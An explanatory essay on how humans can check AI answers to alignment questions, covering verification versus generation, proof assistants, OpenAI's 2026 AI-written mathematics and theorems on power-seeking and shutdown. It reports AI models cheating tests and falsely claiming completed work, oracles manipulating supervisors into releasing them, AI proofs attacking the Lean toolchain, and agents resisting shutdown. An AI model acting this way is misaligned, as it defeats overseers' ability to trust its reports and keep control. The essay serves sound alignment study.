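# Which Alignment Questions Have Answers That Humans Can Check?

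## What does it mean for a human to check an answer about alignment?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its questions range from narrow ones, such as whether a given training method makes a model lie less often, to very broad ones, such as whether a new system is safe to release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a leading proposal for aligning AI far more capable than people, in which AI agents would take over a growing share of alignment research. People would then have to decide which of the agents' answers to act on.

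### Answers from an oracle

Well before today's language models, researchers studied a simple version of this arrangement called an *oracle*, an AI that can act in the world only by answering questions. The LessWrong forum's entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle, including physical security and limits on which questions people may safely ask it. They found that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges".

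Oracles are attractive for alignment because they can influence the world only through their users. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests that researchers could therefore ask an oracle about the technical and conceptual problems of designing AI agents that act on their own. The paper also considers much narrower oracles, confined to one domain such as mathematics.

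But the user is also the weak point, because an oracle in a perfectly sealed box still sends out answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists ways the oracle might use those answers to get released, such as manipulation, bribery, blackmail, or advice whose side effects eventually open the box. Nobody knows how capable such a system would be, so the paper models the worst case, in which the oracle is an agent that gets its maximum reward for escaping and at least one of its possible outputs would lead to escape. The paper also mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" surprisingly often persuaded the supervisor to let it out.

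An AI can give bad answers without any plan to escape. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He sees this mostly on harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check, where users most need an honest report. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures, published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks encourage such behavior, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but they show that a confident report of success can be false.

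*Scheming* is more serious. Under the definition Bowkis and colleagues use, an AI schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A model that sometimes games a test without having a hidden objective is not scheming.

How far we should trust an answer that looks good depends partly on who produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes a police investigator who believes Bob's detailed, consistent alibi, partly because Bob would struggle to make up so much detail without slipping. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could make it up easily, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith calls judging the story *output-focused* evaluation and judging its source *process-focused* evaluation. Most real checking mixes the two. For example, a code review that would catch every innocent bug but miss a deliberately hidden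 one can still be a good review if the manager has separate grounds for thinking that the employee hides nothing. In his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes large parts of alignment as the challenge of coping with changes in how much output-focused checking is available.

If nobody can vouch for the process that produced an AI's answer, the answer can support a decision only as far as people can check it. An answer is *checkable* when a competent human can establish that it is correct, alone or with trusted tools, without relying on the honesty of the AI that gave it. A calculator may be a trusted tool, but a second copy of the same AI is not without further argument. Checking also has to be feasible, and researchers dispute how much easier it is than finding the answer.

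### Three checks on one proposal

Suppose researchers ask an AI how to train a model that does not deceive its users. The AI returns a training method, a proof that the method keeps the rate of deceptive answers below one in a million, code that implements the method, and a claim that any model trained this way is safe to release.

*Correctness* is whether a claim is true as stated. The proof may be the easiest part to check. If the AI wrote it in a formal language, researchers can run it through a proof assistant, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, to learn whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The result doesn't depend on the AI's motives for writing the proof. Researchers can also run the code and compare its output with what the AI reported. They have no comparable procedure for the statement about safety, partly because nobody has yet defined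 precisely what "safe" means in it.

*Relevance* is whether the claim applies to the real system. Suppose the proof assumes that future users will ask the same mix of questions as in the training data, and that training finds the best setting of the network's parameters. Neither assumption is realistic for a large language model in public use. The theorem would still be true, but the researchers could not rely on the one-in-a-million figure for their product. The code has a similar problem if the AI tested it only on a small model and the researchers plan to release a large one.

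Almost all evidence about alignment raises this worry, because researchers cannot safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious damage and see what it does. Instead, they measure an *alignment proxy*, such as the score on an honesty test, that stands in for the property they care about. Or they build a *model organism*, a model they train to have a known flaw so that they can test whether detection methods find it. Someone then has to decide how much a result on the model organism reveals about a different and more capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a question that requires human judgement, and on which a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment.

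*Sufficiency* is whether the claim, even if true and applicable, is enough to justify the decision that depends on it. A model could answer every question honestly and still delete the logs once it has access to a company's servers. A low average rate of deception may also not be enough. A model that deceives in one answer out of a million, and gives a billion answers a day, deceives about a thousand times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those answers are about, and for some uses people would want a *worst-case claim* that the system behaves acceptably in every situation it could meet.

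People can fail at this check by not thinking of the right question. One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a person who wants a design for a fusion power generator but doesn't understand their own needs well enough to know what to ask about it, let alone evaluate it. An AI reviewer would help only partly, because researchers can usually check whether a gap it points to in a safety argument is real, but have nothing specific to check if it reports finding none.

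### The tools available for checking

How far researchers get with any of these checks depends on their tools. Carlsmith sorts research into three domains on that basis, though he calls this picture highly simplified.

In *number-go-up* work, the main question is whether a clear quantitative metric improved. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts internet text. Research on making AI more capable has many such metrics, and alignment research has some too, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats to score well on a task.

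*Normal science* involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what that interpretation predicts. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging such work, and he credits constant contact with experiment and the formal methods of mathematics and logic. He counts mathematics itself as normal science, since people have been decent judges of proofs even without a theorem prover. Evaluation gets harder when experiments and formal methods offer less help. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

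By this standard, humans can check a lot of alignment research. Carlsmith cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that language models fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. A sceptical team can repeat that experiment and test how changing the training data affects the result. Experimenters can also look inside the network and run tests at computer speed, which in Carlsmith's view makes the field "an unusually empowered empirical discipline".

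*Conceptual research* is work that available experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate, so people have to judge it mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreement is widespread and persistent, and he thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating them. His alignment examples include Bostrom's 2014 case for taking the alignment problem seriously and attempts to formalise what an agent is. He also puts safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, at least partly in this category, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

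Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics. Ordinary laboratory science also involves a lot of conceptual thinking. For example, a biologist may have the conceptual insight that two laboratories report conflicting numbers because their instruments measure different things. If an AI had proposed that explanation, the biologist could probably design an experiment to test it.

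Research can also move from one category to another. Early discussions of whether an AI might behave well in training only to deceive its trainers were largely theoretical, but experimenters became better able to test the idea as models grew more capable. Carlsmith requires that the test be available before people need to rely on the work. A forecast of what AI systems will do in ten years has a right answer that anyone will be able to check by then, but that doesn't help someone who must act on the forecast now.

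Carlsmith asks for less than checkability. He wants evaluation good enough to get work of top human quality out of an AI capable of producing it. Philosophers might manage that, since they agree reasonably well about which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions, though he still finds the level of disagreement a reason for pessimism. Someone deciding whether to release a system is in a worse position, because knowing that a safety argument is excellent does not help much if experts are divided on whether it is true.

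### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

We can also sort questions by how well people judge the answers. In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike placed research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues build on it. A *crisp task* has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a stated theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

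In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave some smaller cases, including which of two responses from an AI assistant is less offensive, and whether a human came to harm somewhere in a long series of actions by an AI agent. These seem to be fuzzy for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post about measuring AI capabilities, says a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because people know the goal but can't easily tell whether anyone achieved it. The first case seems fuzzy because it is unclear what counts as offensive. In the second, harm is often clear enough as a concept, but it is hard to find in the record of the agent's actions.

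Bowkis and colleagues add a distinction that matters more for safety, between fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise and those that are hard to supervise. Recognising a bus in a photograph is easy to supervise because nearly everyone can tell whether the answer is right, even though hardly anyone could write down rules for doing it. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* also lacks clear criteria, but human judgement on it is *systematically* flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but when they share the same mistake, a larger panel only makes them more confident in it.

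Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, without good evidence. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, so the error lasted decades before further work corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we cannot count on such correction when judging whether an advanced AI is safe, because the first sign of an error might be a catastrophe.

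Applied to the training proposal, the two ways of sorting give roughly the following.

| Question about the proposal | Main tool for checking it | Carlsmith's domain | Crisp or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proof follow from its assumptions? | Proof assistant | Normal science | Crisp |
| Does the code lower the score on a fixed deception test? | Running the code | Number-go-up | Crisp |
| Do the proof's assumptions hold for the real model? | Experiments, with interpretation | Mostly normal science | Fuzzy |
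| Is all this enough to justify release? | Judgement and argument | Largely conceptual | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

The boundaries are less clear than a table makes them look. In automated red teaming, for example, an AI searches for situations that make another model misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous episode and how to present the results. These choices make the task less crisp than it looks, even though the AI either finds misbehaviour or does not. A human who checks only the final count has not checked any of them. Leike estimates in a post on X that "most alignment research is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

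*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, often by splitting it into easier parts. For example, two AIs might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate new string theory research, no matter how many small tasks it was divided into and how many AI debates they listened to. He expects it to be substantially easier for human experts to evaluate AI-written alignment research that is no better than the best human work.

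## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

People who hand alignment research to an AI save effort only if checking its answers is less work than finding them. For many problems, it clearly is. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an example from cryptography. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone can check a proposed pair in a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds Sudoku puzzles and websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to write, though people can quickly tell whether they work.

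### The case that it usually is

Computer scientists study this gap through a class of problems called *NP*. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a reasonably short piece of evidence, a *certificate*, that a computer can check in polynomial time. That means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. In symbols, there is an efficient checking program V such that:

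the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short certificate w for which V(x, w) accepts

The class *P* contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it.

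NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so we can't use the P ≠ NP conjecture to identify which research questions have this property. For alignment, the argument that checking is easier than finding has to rest on experience with research.

The best-known exchange on this question began with an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that people could not check the AI outputs that matter most, the ones powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. A plan that powerful would work because the AI knew something we don't, so we could not use our own knowledge to work out all its consequences. Yudkowsky thinks that if we could fully understand a plan's effects in advance, the AI behind it would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century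 who sees a correct design for an air conditioner and still cannot understand why the air comes out cold.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) that this was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he gave several from fields he knew. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce it. Physicists can verify that general relativity explains known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it. He thought the same was true of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, but acknowledged that other people have different intuitions about those.

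Several of his examples depend on the checker being able to try the thing out. He found it completely clear that checking a computer chip is easier than designing one if the checker can run experiments on it, and he found software easier to check if the checker can use it and get good tests from its author. Even Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century observer could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Researchers can also try out many alignment ideas on small models, but they cannot safely try out a plan whose failure would be a catastrophe.

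Peer review is another everyday example, since reviewing a paper takes much less work than writing one. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that this is true only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either. He also thought that people delegating work to AI need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right for fraud that does limited damage before anyone catches it, but a single deception by a very capable system might do too much damage.

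### Programs that halt, and products that disappoint

Wentworth's main counterexample comes from the theory of computation. It is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops), but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* gives the short proof in plain language. Suppose someone had written a program, *would_it_stop*, that correctly predicted whether any given program would stop. We could then write a contrary program that takes another program as input, uses *would_it_stop* to predict whether that program stops when given itself as input, and does the opposite. If we give the contrary program itself as input, it stops if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so nobody can write *would_it_stop*. The same is true of programs that would answer many other simple questions about programs, such as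 whether a program will ever print a 5.

However, the author needs only one halting program and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program that anyone might send. Christiano responded that the checker can reject any program it can't follow and ask for one that obviously halts. Similarly, if he asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

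This works if the checker knows when it is confused. Wentworth worried about an author who looks for cases that fool the checker. We can send back a program we don't understand, but we have no reason to if we wrongly think we understand it.

He made a broader version of the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), using the things in his house. If he deeply researched one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually expect to find flaws that he had missed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he sometimes gets a sore neck at his desk, and realises only after some examination that the chair and screen have been holding it at a bad angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers miss. Wentworth expects that when people delegate alignment work to AI, it will go wrong in the same way, because they won't know what to pay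 attention to.

Wentworth tested one of his examples, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows some of the room's air outside, and warm air leaks in to replace it. A buyer who feels the cold air from the front may not notice the leak. *Preregistration: Air Conditioner Test* (Wentworth, 2022) says that the official efficiency rating puts 80% of its weight on conditions in which it is only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors, when the leak has little effect. Wentworth and Christiano both predicted how much a second hose would help. Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that it helped much less than either expected on the measure he had fixed in advance. But he concluded that this measure mostly failed to capture what he wanted to know. He thinks his later analysis of the data is more accurate, but warns readers to be suspicious of it because he had not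 planned it beforehand.

A motivated person with the product in front of him had trouble checking one claim about it, which supports Wentworth's view that checking can be hard. But the person chose the product because he already suspected a problem, so we can't infer much from this example about how common such cases are.

Some commenters on Wentworth's 2024 post thought he was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano's claim was that checking is easier than finding. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter pointed out that he can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

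The commenters are right about how checking compares with finding, and that comparison shows how much work an AI could save. But someone deciding whether to release a system also needs to know whether a check can be finished in time. A check that takes ten years may be far easier than a discovery that took a hundred, and still be no use for a decision due next month. Wentworth replied that a single property can block delegation if people must get it right to survive and cannot easily verify it. His candidates include strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations as ours does.

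### What makes an answer easy to check

How hard an answer is to check depends largely on whether it says that something exists or that something holds in every case. We can confirm that some prompt makes a model reveal a password by running the model on one such prompt, called a *witness*. To confirm that the model keeps the password secret for all prompts, we have to rule out every exception. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 possible prompts just ten tokens long, and testing a sample of them supports only a statistical conclusion.

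Alignment proposals often combine a claim that something exists with a claim about all cases. An AI might claim that a training method exists that makes a model behave acceptably on all inputs. The AI can supply the method as the witness, but the checker still has to establish that the model behaves acceptably on every input.

The same difference appears in Wentworth and Christiano's argument about software security. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a vulnerability, but said it is quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. He therefore expected AI systems to do much of the searching, and he asked for an example of a reported vulnerability that is really hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano answered that he had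 looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He added that a sceptic could measure how long people take to confirm known flaws, and in software could settle a dispute by running the attack. A report of a vulnerability is a "there exists" claim, and a working attack is a witness for it. But an AI's report that the code has *no* vulnerabilities is a "for all" claim, which running an attack cannot confirm.

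Whoever produces an answer can sometimes make it easier to check by supplying a certificate, which is evidence that the answer is correct. For example, n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. That proof covers infinitely many cases and takes a few seconds to check. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two primes, but someone who receives only a very large product may be unable to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If they also receive the primes, they can check quickly. A checker can therefore make its job much easier by rejecting answers that come without suitable evidence. Many websites do something similar when they let users post only simple formatted text, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless.

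For some claims, we don't know what certificate to ask for. Wentworth imagines an AI that offers him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Similarly, he says formal tools can check whether outsourced code meets a specification, but writing down exactly what he wants often takes as much work as writing the code.

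An answer is also harder to check when its author is an adversary, who can put a flaw where reviewers are least likely to look. Reviewers can take years to find a flaw even when the author isn't trying to hide it. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed. The flaw was easy to confirm once Heawood had shown it.

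Christiano doubts that deception is usually easier than doing the work well. He expects that someone trying hard to make hardware that experts will judge useful would typically make useful hardware, and that a convincing fake would be much harder to build. This is plausible for hardware, because experts can run it. It is less clear for an argument that a system is safe, since a persuasive wrong argument may take no more work than a correct one.

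### How far to trust an accepted answer

Even a good checker makes mistakes, and they matter more when right answers are rare. Suppose one proposal in 100 is right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted proposal has only about a 16% chance of being right.

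In general, if a share p of proposals is right, and the checker accepts a share a of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, then:

P(right, given accepted) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

The following table keeps p at 1% and changes the checker.

| Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Accepted out of 10,000 | Chance that an accepted one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 right, 495 wrong | 16% |
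| 100% | 5% | 100 right, 495 wrong | 17% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 right, about 10 wrong | 91% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 right, about 10 wrong | 83% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from a low *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong proposals that the checker accepts. This is a good argument for Christiano's policy of rejecting whatever the checker cannot follow. A strict checker that rejects half of the right proposals still does far better than a lenient one, if its strictness keeps out wrong ones.

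A second reviewer with the original error rates would raise the 16% to about 78% if the two reviewers made mistakes independently, but that is unlikely on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

A weak checker becomes less reliable when an AI can make repeated attempts. Suppose every answer the AI proposes is wrong, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the check. If researchers keep asking for new proposals until one passes, there is about a 99% chance that they will accept a wrong answer within 100 attempts. If each wrong answer has a 0.1% chance of passing, that chance falls to about 10%.

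### Training an AI to win approval

Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Wei considers the gap between solving and verifying one of the most important ideas in AI now that this training works well. But if the reward depends on a reviewer's approval, a wrong answer that the reviewer accepts earns the same reward as a right one.

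Suppose that the 495 wrong proposals accepted by the first checker in the table contain a kind of mistake that it never notices, and that it always notices the mistakes in the other 9,405. Training for approval teaches the AI to stop producing proposals like those 9,405. If the remaining proposals keep their old proportions, there are 100 right ones for every 495 wrong ones. The checker accepts every wrong one, so its false-acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 100%.

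Right proposals have become more common too, so an accepted proposal still has about a 16% chance of being right. Training has removed only the mistakes that the checker would have caught. But the checker now approves 99% of proposals, up from 6%, and the developers could easily mistake this for a large improvement. Further training may make accepted proposals less likely to be right, because wrong proposals now pass every time and right ones only 95% of the time.

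Real training might not go this way. It may also make the model better at research, so that right answers become more common relative to convincing wrong ones. The outcome depends partly on which kind of answer is easier for the model to learn to produce, and on how many mistakes the reviewer misses at the start.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this because human raters make predictable errors. A model that learns to predict their approval accurately must also learn those errors, and a model that maximises approval will exploit them. He similarly argues that training a model against a tool that detects bad intentions in its internal workings would partly select for intentions that are harder to detect. He does not measure how strong either effect is. Developers could estimate the new false-acceptance rate by giving reviewers wrong answers from the trained model, but they would need another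 way to know that those answers were wrong.

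## What does a machine-checked proof establish about a real AI system?

Human reviewers become less reliable when the AI they review learns what persuades them. Persuasion doesn't affect a proof assistant's results. When an answer is a theorem, a proof assistant is the closest thing alignment researchers have to a checker that almost never accepts a false one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that many mathematicians use. The user defines every concept in the theorem, usually by importing definitions from a shared library called mathlib, and then writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. The proof follows, typically as a list of short commands called *tactics*, such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". Lean runs the tactics to produce a *proof term*, which records every logical step. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that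 term.

The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove B, the author gives this function a proof of A, and the kernel checks that the proof has type A. A proof that every whole number has some property is also a function, which takes any whole number n and returns a proof that n has the property. To check a long proof, the kernel does a huge number of these simple type checks.

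Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. For the same reason, nobody has to trust an AI that writes the proof. A fallible reviewer might eventually accept a bad proof if the AI kept submitting them, but Lean would reject a million bad proofs of a false statement unless the AI found a bug in the tools.

The user still has to trust a few things, starting with the axioms. Lean's reference manual lists three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice. An author can declare others, or leave a gap in the proof with a placeholder called *sorry*. If an AI declared the theorem itself as an axiom, the kernel would accept the resulting proof, but the user can catch this with a command that prints every axiom the theorem depends on.

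An AI might also attack the tools. The manual separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean code can do anything on the computer that builds it, including changing how Lean interprets the theorem. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A human writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves the human's statement.

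The kernel could have a bug too, so it helps to have a second one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can verify all of mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Lean's page for comparator describes an option to use another independent kernel, so that a false proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a theorem that looks right but means something else. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case no system satisfies them and Lean will accept a proof that every system satisfying them is safe.

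### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematicians had to apply all this to AI-written proofs on a large scale when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". About 42% of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it released a 249-page document of ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

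OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised October results could have problems, and one surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts.

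Infobae also quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the more than half that lack Lean verification, which will be slow for humans to check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

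Asking another AI is quicker but settles little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's own ChatGPT about the high-profile results. It called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Without a proof that someone can check, we don't know whether ChatGPT or the model that produced the result was wrong.

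The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. The number of failures doesn't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is true, but it matters for how far to trust the other results, because a fallible filter lets through more mistakes that look convincing when it has more wrong answers to check.

Even the formally verified results can be hard to use. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to approximate the answer even slightly better than the best standard method does. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he is "pretty sure" the proof is right because it has a Lean certificate, though apparently no human had understood it or more than a few of the others. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for much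 of her career and found much of the manuscript unclear. Mathematicians who read a proof usually learn why the theorem is true and what else the method might prove, but they learn neither from knowing that Lean accepted it.

A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but Lean has not checked the written proof.

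Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians want a proof that it exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI announced one in October. Accepting it depended on whether its formal statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a committee of five physicists checked this in the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

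Peter Woit, of Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the Yang-Mills problem excludes arguments that only show that a sequence of approximations has some limit, unless other techniques establish properties of that limit. Woit says OpenAI produced exactly this sort of argument. Both sides can accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether it solves the problem, even though the problem has an official written description, which most alignment questions lack.

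### A true theorem about power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves what is probably the best-known theorem in alignment. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, since both help with most goals. The theorem makes part of their argument precise.

Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy earns the most reward possible. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and choose between three other final states. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There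 are 24 possible orders, and shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the optimal policy is to stay on. With n alternatives to shutdown, the share is:

n / (n + 1)

With 99 alternatives, staying on is optimal for 99% of the orders.

The general theorem replaces this counting with a symmetry condition. The condition holds when relabelling some states would turn the options after action B into part of the options after action A. In that case, A is optimal at least as often as B across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states. "Most reward functions" has this special sense in the paper. *Power* is defined as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from a state by acting optimally for a randomly chosen reward function. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4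 for staying on, because an agent that stays on can choose the best of three final states.

People worried about AI risk often cited the theorem as mathematical support for the informal argument. But the theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, and the paper acknowledges that trained networks rarely do so in complex environments. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment.

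Turner later joined the critics of this use. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that changes a network's parameters, and that we should not assume the resulting network wants reward or acts to maximise it. We may therefore learn little about what training produces by studying a policy that is optimal for the reward function. In a later comment on LessWrong, he said he sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper. He objected to what people would conclude from the proof, though he found no error in it.

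Turner still endorsed his follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its parameters can redirect it to each of many outcomes. If most of those outcomes involve staying on, most parameter settings lead to staying on. This is closer to real training, but developers choose a reward for a purpose, rather than at random, and then test the result. What is true of most settings may therefore be a poor guide to the settings they use.

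### Theorems about shutdown

Other researchers have tried to prove that an agent with a particular design would accept shutdown. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate utility functions, which cover, in order of priority, deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that gains on lower priorities can never make up for violating a higher one.

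For example, suppose the weights are set so that the agent loses 100 points for ignoring a shutdown command, and the other four utilities together never differ by more than 99 points between any two actions. Then obeying is always best, provided the agent recognises the command. If its learned deference function assigns no penalty to ignoring an unusually worded command, the agent has no reason to obey it.

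Nayebi allows for such mistakes. One of the theorems covers agents that act over many steps and can create other agents. If each utility function has a small enough mean-squared error, and the agent's planning is close enough to optimal, the theorem bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties. But mean-squared error is an average, so a function that is off by 1 in one situation in 10,000, and perfect otherwise, has an error of only 0.0001. If an attacker can bring about that situation at will, the average is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

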